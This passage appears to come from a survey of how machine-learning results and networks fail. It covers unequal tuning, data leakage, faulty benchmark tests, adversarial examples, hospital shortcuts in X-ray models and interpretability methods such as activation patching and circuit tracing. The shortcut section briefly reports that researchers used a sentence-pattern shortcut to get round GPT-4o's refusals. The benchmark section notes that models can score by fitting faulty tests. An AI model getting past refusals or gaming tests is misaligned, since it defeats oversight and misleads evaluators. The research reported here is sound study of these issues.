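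Tuning models equally has overturned published rankings. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs that had beaten it in published results at predicting the next word. They gave all three the same automated search for good settings. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that a prediction leaves open, so lower is better. All the models had 24 to 28 million weights and were tested on text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection.

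| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, a design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, the noise was about 0.4 points, and they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so luck doesn't explain the reversal. They couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network had already been tuned more thoroughly by its inventors. On a third data set, the two designs were nearly level. In an ablation, using the same table of word representations for input and output, a feature separate from the choice of design, was worth about 6 points, more than any gap between the tuned designs.

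Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together. Four years of papers had claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues judged the real gains to be "marginal at best". One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than competing methods did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, against 41.1% for the network the other methods used. The code for a 2019 paper froze the batch normalisation parameters, which added two points, but the paper didn't mention this. Most papers had also used test scores to choose which version of a model to report. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each one properly, most performed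 about equally well.

People tend to re-test claims they already doubt, so these re-tests don't show that most claimed gains are false. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a better idea of the general risk. On five tasks covering images, language and biology, they varied one source of chance at a time and trained 200 times for each. Changing which examples went into the training set caused the most variance in results. Changing the starting weights or the order of the examples generally caused less than half as much. The search for good settings added about as much variance as the starting weights. A paper that varies only the starting weights therefore understates the noise, even if it reports many seeds.

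Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total noise was about as large as published improvements on the same tasks, and some of the improvements probably weren't statistically significant. They recommend varying as many sources of chance as possible, which they found could bring an estimate closer to an ideal one that needs 51 times as much computing. But a developer whose training run occupies a data centre for months can't repeat it often enough to measure the noise this way.

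### When the test is at fault

A comparison can also fail because the test is faulty. Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information it wouldn't have in real use, such as test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined work on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

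Benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models, can also contain errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks widely used to measure progress. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The rate of faults in the whole set may be much lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But 82 tasks are 16% of the set, and rankings of the best models may depend on differences of a few points. A model could gain those points by having seen a task in training, or by writing its solution in the form that a faulty test accepts.

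Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two senses of "reproducible". In the first, a second team gets similar numbers from the same experiment. In the second, the conclusion still holds when the set-up changes. Deep learning is well placed for the first, because researchers can copy code, data and models exactly, although different implementations of the same algorithm can still perform differently. It does worse on the second, as the LSTM comparison showed. With batch normalisation, the speed-up reproduced easily but the explanation for it did not.

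In *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the trouble to confusing exploratory research, which looks for promising ideas, with confirmatory research, which tests a claim stated in advance. They argue that most empirical work in the field is exploratory but researchers present it as confirmatory. By that standard, the handwritten-digit plots of 2015 were a good reason to investigate covariate shift. The noise experiment of 2018 was much closer to a confirmatory test, because the covariate-shift explanation made a clear prediction that could fail.

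### Does progress need explanations?

In December 2017, the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at a leading conference with a talk he had written with Ben Recht. He said that machine learning had become alchemy. He noted that alchemists had produced useful metals, dyes and glass while believing false theories. One of his examples was batch normalisation. Researchers said it worked by reducing covariate shift, but they hadn't defined the shift properly, shown that the method reduced it, or shown that reducing it would speed up training. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing software, but he wanted something better for systems that affect health care and elections.

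Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, replied that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade despite good evidence that they worked.

LeCun's history is a good argument against waiting for a theory before using a method, but it is a weaker answer to Rahimi because he was also asking for simple experiments. The year after Rahimi's talk, Santurkar and colleagues, who cited it, refuted the accepted explanation without a new theory. They trained ordinary networks on a standard data set and added noise, an experiment that anyone who had read the 2015 paper could have run.

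The gains from scaling since then mostly support LeCun on the pace of progress. Developers made models far more capable by using more data, more computing power and larger networks, without first settling why the networks generalise. Scaling laws also let them predict a model's final loss before training it, and Nguyen points out that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude. Most alchemists had no such testable predictions. Nguyen thinks scaling has even reduced the need for explanation, because developers can improve performance more predictably by adding computing power than by looking for its causes.

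Rahimi's side can reply that a predicted loss is an average, so it doesn't identify a model's dangerous or mistaken behaviours. Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks developers may be able to reach more general capabilities by optimising performance measures, but preventing serious harm requires understanding whether a system will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions. Good benchmark scores are poor evidence that it will, because a benchmark covers only situations somebody thought to include. Nguyen also notes that nobody calls medicine alchemy, even though it works with incomplete explanations. He thinks deep learning is different because researchers often can't tell whether to look for an explanation in single units, whole layers, the training process or the data.

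The wrong explanation of batch normalisation probably did little harm, because the method sped up training whether or not engineers believed the explanation. At worst, it may have discouraged some from trying methods that increased covariate shift and would have worked just as well. After a failure, a wrong explanation does more harm, because engineers use it to choose the repair. A team that blamed a failed training run on covariate shift might spend weeks stabilising the layer inputs when the learning rate was too high.

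## What in the data or the input makes a network fail?

A network can train as planned and score well on its test, yet still misread an image that people recognize easily. Researchers have looked for the causes of such mistakes in both the training data and the inputs that the network gets wrong. They have argued longest about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer.

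### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples by keeping a network's weights fixed and searching for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. This worked for every image and network they tried. In one demonstration, a leading classifier labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

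They described the failures as lying in "pockets", small regions of wrong answers close to ordinary images that random changes rarely hit. On handwritten digits, targeted pixel changes, typically about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise about 16 times as strong, the network still classified half the digits correctly.

Different networks seem to share some of the pockets, which suggests that they aren't accidents of one training run. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a second network, with half as many units in each layer, 20.3% of the time. Slightly stronger random noise never fooled the second network. Some adversarial examples also worked on networks trained on separate images.

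*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause: networks behave too much like linear functions of their inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each one by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the products. If random noise raises or lowers each number by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.055. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the numbers with positive weights by 0.01 and lower the rest by the same amount. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.1.

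This explains how invisible changes can add up, and why simple classifiers with no hidden layers have the same weakness. It also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. But it doesn't identify what in the data makes those weights useful to learn.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks learn real patterns in their training data. A photograph may contain a faint texture that people can't see but that helps predict whether it shows a cat. The paper called this a non-robust feature because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor features such as ears and tails over non-robust ones.

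To test the idea, they picked a random class for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the resulting data set look wrong. They trained a new network only on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10 it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

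In a stricter second version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for instance, were labelled "cat". The visible features now consistently matched the wrong label, so a network that learned from ears and tails would call real dogs cats. A network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

They also used ordinary training on a data set from which they had filtered out most non-robust features, and the resulting network was much harder to fool. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which such a network was attacked with changes of up to 3 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. It still got 42.2% of images right, against 3.7% for a network trained on unfiltered data. At 8 steps its accuracy fell to 2.0%, so filtering the data removed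 only part of the weakness.

### Some of them are bugs

The relabelling experiment drew several objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that visible features in the alterations could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% score on the random-label version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed-class version to rule this out, because visible features in that version lead to wrong answers.

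Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on photographs that he had mislabelled but not altered, and it also did well on the normal test set. He concluded that the original result was a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues thought this supported their view. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that error learns a link between green and frogs that helps it recognise actual frogs.

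The most damaging objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary adversarial examples fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-class experiment with these alterations, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. The network therefore learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs from these alterations.

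He also built a data set with no non-robust features, made of nearly black and nearly white squares with 10% of the labels wrong. Tiny changes to the input could fool a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, but not one trained for a single pass through the data, so the cause here was overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to deny that bugs exist, only to show that removing them would not be enough. That position is reasonable but weaker than their paper's title suggests.

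Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are. They trained four more copies of a network with different seeds and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. With changes of up to 3 brightness steps, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the copies, so they were probably bugs. With changes of up to 8 steps, almost none were bugs. A training method that favours flatter solutions cut the share at 3 steps from 40% to 16%, but left the non-robust features as easy to manipulate as before. Reducing one kind of failure without the other is good evidence that they have different causes.

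Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units. The overlap usually causes little interference, but an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once. Elhage and colleagues suggested the connection in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but hesitated to say how much it matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Changing the data so that the networks represented more features generally made them more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition.

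In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against adversarial examples reduces superposition, which they measured indirectly. A reduction would also appear if the training lowered vulnerability and superposition independently. They say that no explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted. Several may be right, since linearity describes how small input changes add up, while non-robust features and superposition describe what those changes act on.

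Language models have a related weakness, though the changes to the input are visible. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, could more than double the chance of a wrong answer from reasoning models of early 2025. The researchers found the sentences by attacking a cheaper model, so this weakness, too, is not limited to one network.

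### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Networks can also fail when nobody is attacking them. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a pattern that works on the training and test data but fails elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, classify non-robust features as shortcuts because they found these features much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image.

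The best-known shortcut comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. They scored the network by the chance that it would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

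Ranking each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate would have scored 0.861 on the first test. The images contained enough information to identify the hospital, since a network trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient.

This shows only that the shortcut was available. Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data to change the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources. With equal rates, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the two training sources. With a tenfold difference, it scored higher on images from the training sources but not on those from Indiana. Because they changed only the rates, this is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the network to rely on which hospital an image came from.

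This explanation is still general and may not identify the cause of a particular prediction. When the network flags a Mount Sinai patient whose lungs show obvious pneumonia, the signs in the lungs and the hospital's marker may each have been enough to produce the flag.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models can learn a grammatical shortcut in which they associate a sentence pattern with a subject. A model may then answer a nonsense question as if it were about geography because the question follows the pattern of a geography question. The researchers found the effect in models including GPT-4o, released in 2024, and used it to get round GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests.

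### When the data leave the answer open

In the X-ray case, the data favoured the wrong pattern. Sometimes the data don't favour any one pattern, and which one the network learns depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

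They illustrate this with epidemics. In the first weeks, cases grow at a rate equal to the daily infection rate minus the daily recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and about 6% under the second. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between the pairs.

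D'Amour and colleagues then trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the normal test set was nearly constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points. They found similar patterns in medical networks. For example, networks that detected diabetic eye disease equally well on the usual test set differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

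Two networks can start training almost identical and still end up making different predictions. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After training, the resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained from different seeds, and any two typically disagreed on roughly one test image in ten. Tiny differences grow during training because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. Graphics processors can introduce such differences by themselves, because they may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

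Language models seem steadier across random seeds, on average. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Most runs developed very similarly, though a few were outliers. These models had at most 410 million weights, far fewer than leading models. Steady averages can also hide differences on individual questions.

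Language models also usually choose each word partly at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the models' error came from inconsistency between attempts rather than from repeating the same mistake. The share due to inconsistency grew as the models reasoned for longer. An investigator therefore learns very little from rerunning a failed prompt once and getting a good answer.

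Chance also complicates the search for causes in the training data. Suppose a network misreads a particular stop sign, and its developer suspects a batch of mislabelled images. The developer retrains without the batch, and the new network reads the sign correctly. If 30% of networks trained on the original data would misread the sign, retraining on that same data with a new random seed would have given this result 70% of the time. Ten correct networks in a row, all trained without the batch, would be much better evidence, since chance alone would produce them only about 3% of the time.

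In this example, the seed was probably a but-for cause of the original failure, because most other seeds would have avoided it. But nobody could have known beforehand which seeds were safe. The 30% risk is more useful to an engineer because better data might lower it, though developers of large models can rarely afford enough training runs to measure it.

### Heatmaps of a single decision

An analyst who can't retrain the network can still study how it handled one input. The most popular tool for images is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much a slight change would alter the network's score for its answer. Other methods modify this calculation to produce cleaner pictures.

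A clean saliency map can be misleading. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed. The simplest maps did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, and some methods still outlined the object as if the network had learned to recognise it. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network.

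A method that passes these checks depends on the network in some way, but it may still give wrong answers about the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that divide credit for an output among the inputs, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In these methods, the credits must add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for some baseline input.

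Suppose a loan model uses only debt. It gives an applicant who owes $10,000 a refusal score of 0.7, and would give her 0.2 if she owed nothing, so debt must get credit for the whole 0.5 difference. In one model, the score rises steadily with debt, so paying off $1,000 would help her. In another, the score climbs to 0.9 at $8,000 and then falls to 0.7 at $10,000, so paying off $1,000 would hurt her. The credit is the same in both models, so she can't tell from it which one she faces.

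Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with this adding-up property and one other common property can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a small change to an input would raise the output. The result holds for any sufficiently rich class of models, including neural networks. It is a worst-case result, so the methods may still work on a particular network, but the credits alone aren't enough to tell when they do. Rerunning the loan model with $1,000 less debt would answer the applicant's question.

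### Searching for the causes of a crash

The same approach works for failures that unfold over time, if someone can replay them. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated car driving along a track with obstacles. A neural network steered the car using laser scans of the track. The method requires the ability to rerun the simulation with different obstacles, but not access to the network's weights.

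The method builds on the Halpern-Pearl approach to causation and gives each obstacle a switch that makes it present or absent. It starts from an empty track and looks for a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. It excludes obstacles the car never observed, since they can't have affected the steering. The car must also hit the same obstacle as before, because removing one obstacle can send the car into another, which would be a different crash with its own causes.

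Each additional obstacle doubles the number of possible sets, so to save time, Elimelech and colleagues first ran a few hundred simulations with random obstacles removed. They used the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, tried the most responsible obstacles first, and then dropped any that were unnecessary.

In tests on 32 crashes, two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce the crash, and the faster search found a set as small as the exhaustive search did. On tracks with 15 obstacles, the faster search needed a median of 399 simulations when it used 200 for the estimates, compared with 1,152 for the exhaustive search. On tracks with six obstacles, it needed 237, compared with 64 for the exhaustive search, because the estimates took more simulations than they saved.

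An engineer who can reproduce a crash may still not know how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash into obstacle 6. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full track does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles alone would not cause it. This is another case of overdetermination, because obstacles 1 and 3 can replace each other.

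A tester looking for more examples of a rare failure can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and vary everything else. Someone who wants to prevent the failure needs to start from the full track instead and look for a smallest set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Yaacov and colleagues ruled out removing the obstacle that the car hit, since that would be a trivial answer.

They tried this second search on 1,500 crashes in two simulators. As before, estimating responsibility first reduced the number of simulations, by about 5% to 78% depending on the track and the number of obstacles. They then looked for a similar scene without the crash by moving only the obstacles the search had identified. In nearly every setting, this found scenes closer to the original than two rival methods did.

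The method counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so preventing the original crash doesn't necessarily make the car safe. The method also doesn't examine the inside of the network, so it can identify which obstacles to move but not why the network steered as it did. Both studies assume that the same scene always produces the same drive. Applying the method to a real collision, such as the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, would first require a simulation accurate enough to reproduce it.

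### Sorting failures into groups

Engineers who have hundreds of failures often start by sorting them into groups. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of doing this. In the best one, an existing image network converts each image that caused a failure into a list of numbers, a second program shortens the lists, and a third groups the images whose lists are similar. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. For a network that checks whether car seats are occupied, one group might consist of child seats with a bag in them.

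Attaoui and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks, including detecting drowsy drivers and children left in cars. They introduced causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a badly set camera, so they could check the groups against known causes. With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group shared one cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The methods also worked when a cause accounted for fewer than 10% of the failures. Causes that engineers think of in advance may be easier to separate than unexpected ones that appear in use.

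Sorting failures into groups takes less work than searching for the causes of each one, and it can reveal a pattern that no single failure would. But a feature that the images in a group share may not have caused the failures. If most of the child seats with bags were also in dark cars, the darkness might be the cause. An engineer can find out by removing the bag, photographing the seat again in the same light, and running the network on the new image.

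## Can the computation behind an output be identified inside the network?

An engineer who removes the bag from a child seat and runs the network again can show that the bag caused a mistake, but not what the network did with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which internal values produced an output and what those values represent. Their basic experiment, activation patching, copies an internal value from one run of a network into another.

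### Copying a value between runs

Suppose a language model reads "Ana and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to" and correctly continues with "Ana". To find where in the network this answer comes from, a researcher also needs an altered sentence with a different answer, such as "Ana and Tom found a key. Ana gave it to". The experiment then has three runs:

1. The researcher runs the original sentence and saves every internal value. The model gives each possible next word a raw score, and the score for "Ana" minus the score for "Tom" is 4.0.
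2. The researcher runs the altered sentence. The difference is now −1.0, so the model prefers "Tom".
3. The researcher runs the altered sentence again, but overwrites one internal value with the one saved from the original run and lets the later layers respond. The difference rises to 2.5.

The two sentences differ by 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0, and the patch recovered 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5 of that. The normalised score is 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.7, so this one value restored 70% of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it completely restored the original preference.

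Repeating this for each component shows where the network carries the information about who gave the key. Probes can detect information that the network never uses. Patching avoids this problem because it changes a value inside the network and measures the effect on the output. But the result depends on how the researcher altered the sentence. If the researcher had changed "key" to "coin" instead, the scores would barely have moved, and patching would have revealed nothing about how the model handles names.

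The direction of copying also matters. Suppose two components both carry the giver's name and either is enough for the right answer. Copying either one into the altered run restores the whole effect, so each scores 1. Copying the altered value of just one into the original run changes nothing, because the other component still has the right name. If the network needed both components, the results would be reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction can't tell these cases apart.

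### From values to algorithms

A single unit rarely has one clear meaning, partly because of superposition. Researchers therefore usually look for features, which are things a network represents, such as "this text is in French". They typically treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units' values. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that there are alternatives to circuits. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states.

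Causal abstraction is more demanding because it requires a network's internal states to match the steps of a stated algorithm. For the sentence about the key, the algorithm might first determine whether the giver is named first or second, and then output the other name. To test this, a researcher takes another sentence in which the giver is named first, "Eva and Max found a coin. Eva gave it to". If we run the algorithm on the original sentence but replace the result of its first step with "first", it outputs "Tom". The researcher then makes the matching change in the network, by copying the values that supposedly hold this result from its run on the coin sentence into its run on the key sentence, and checks whether it also outputs "Tom". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs match, and a perfect match between network and algorithm requires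 100%.

### Networks that add like a clock

One of the most complete explanations so far is of a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those perfectly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

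The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, and combines two numbers using the trigonometric identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a single circle, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, so the network uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that nearly wins on one circle does badly on others.

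Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the weights, and a sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five step sizes reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also explained the delay. The network first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the circular mechanism, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last stage, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

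In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks often learn a different way to add. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock and a common alternative the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 11 and 2, and both sums equal 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the slice of the face that contains the midpoint.

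The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of the sums right.

Both algorithms can reach 100% accuracy, so test scores don't distinguish them. Which one a network learned depended largely on attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the text contributes to the others. As Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, networks switched abruptly from Clock to Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. This is another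 example of underspecification, here in the networks' internal mechanisms, so an investigator can't assume that a mechanism found in one network explains an error by another.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks work the same way therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Someone trying to predict errors needs the detail, because only the Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers.

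A mechanism can look more complicated than it is when it is analysed with the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply use a sparse set of step sizes and an algorithm much like the one for addition. These networks had seemed to use every step size at once, which researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm, because the analysis used a tool suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers of the same number and add the exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5. The sparse set of step sizes becomes visible once the numbers are arranged by their exponents.

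### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a complete list of the algorithms they might use. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a way to diagram the steps behind a single output. Researchers train a component that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of each layer, and substitute it into the model. Only a few of its features are active on any one prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, where the points are active features and the arrows show how much each one contributes to later features and to the output.

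Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examines a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with something closer to a memorised association.

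The same paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. That is a low rate for someone investigating a failure, who can't choose a different prompt. The graphs also don't show how the model computed its attention patterns, and they include error terms for whatever the substitute component fails to reproduce. When Anthropic released the software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

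In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal representations of words that a model might say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the model's present and future words, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per word in the model's vocabulary. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such rates of change.

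Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the other activations unchanged, the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

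Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, by about 17% at the median. This suggests that the model uses the unspoken step before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

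Another experiment shows that a model can represent information without using it for a given task. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but the representation affected only the choice of author. An investigator who saw "Spanish" in the lens and concluded that this representation caused the model to continue in Spanish would have been wrong.

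Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a theory of human thought in which a small amount of information is available for reporting and reasoning while most processing happens without it. The causal results don't depend on that comparison. The representations account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, yet disrupting them badly damaged multi-step reasoning, though it barely affected tasks such as sentiment classification. The lens can name only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, which may explain some of the failed swaps. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

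### Components that take over

Researchers can miss an internal cause because the network compensates when they remove it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Ana and Tom. A few attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, copied the correct name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over.

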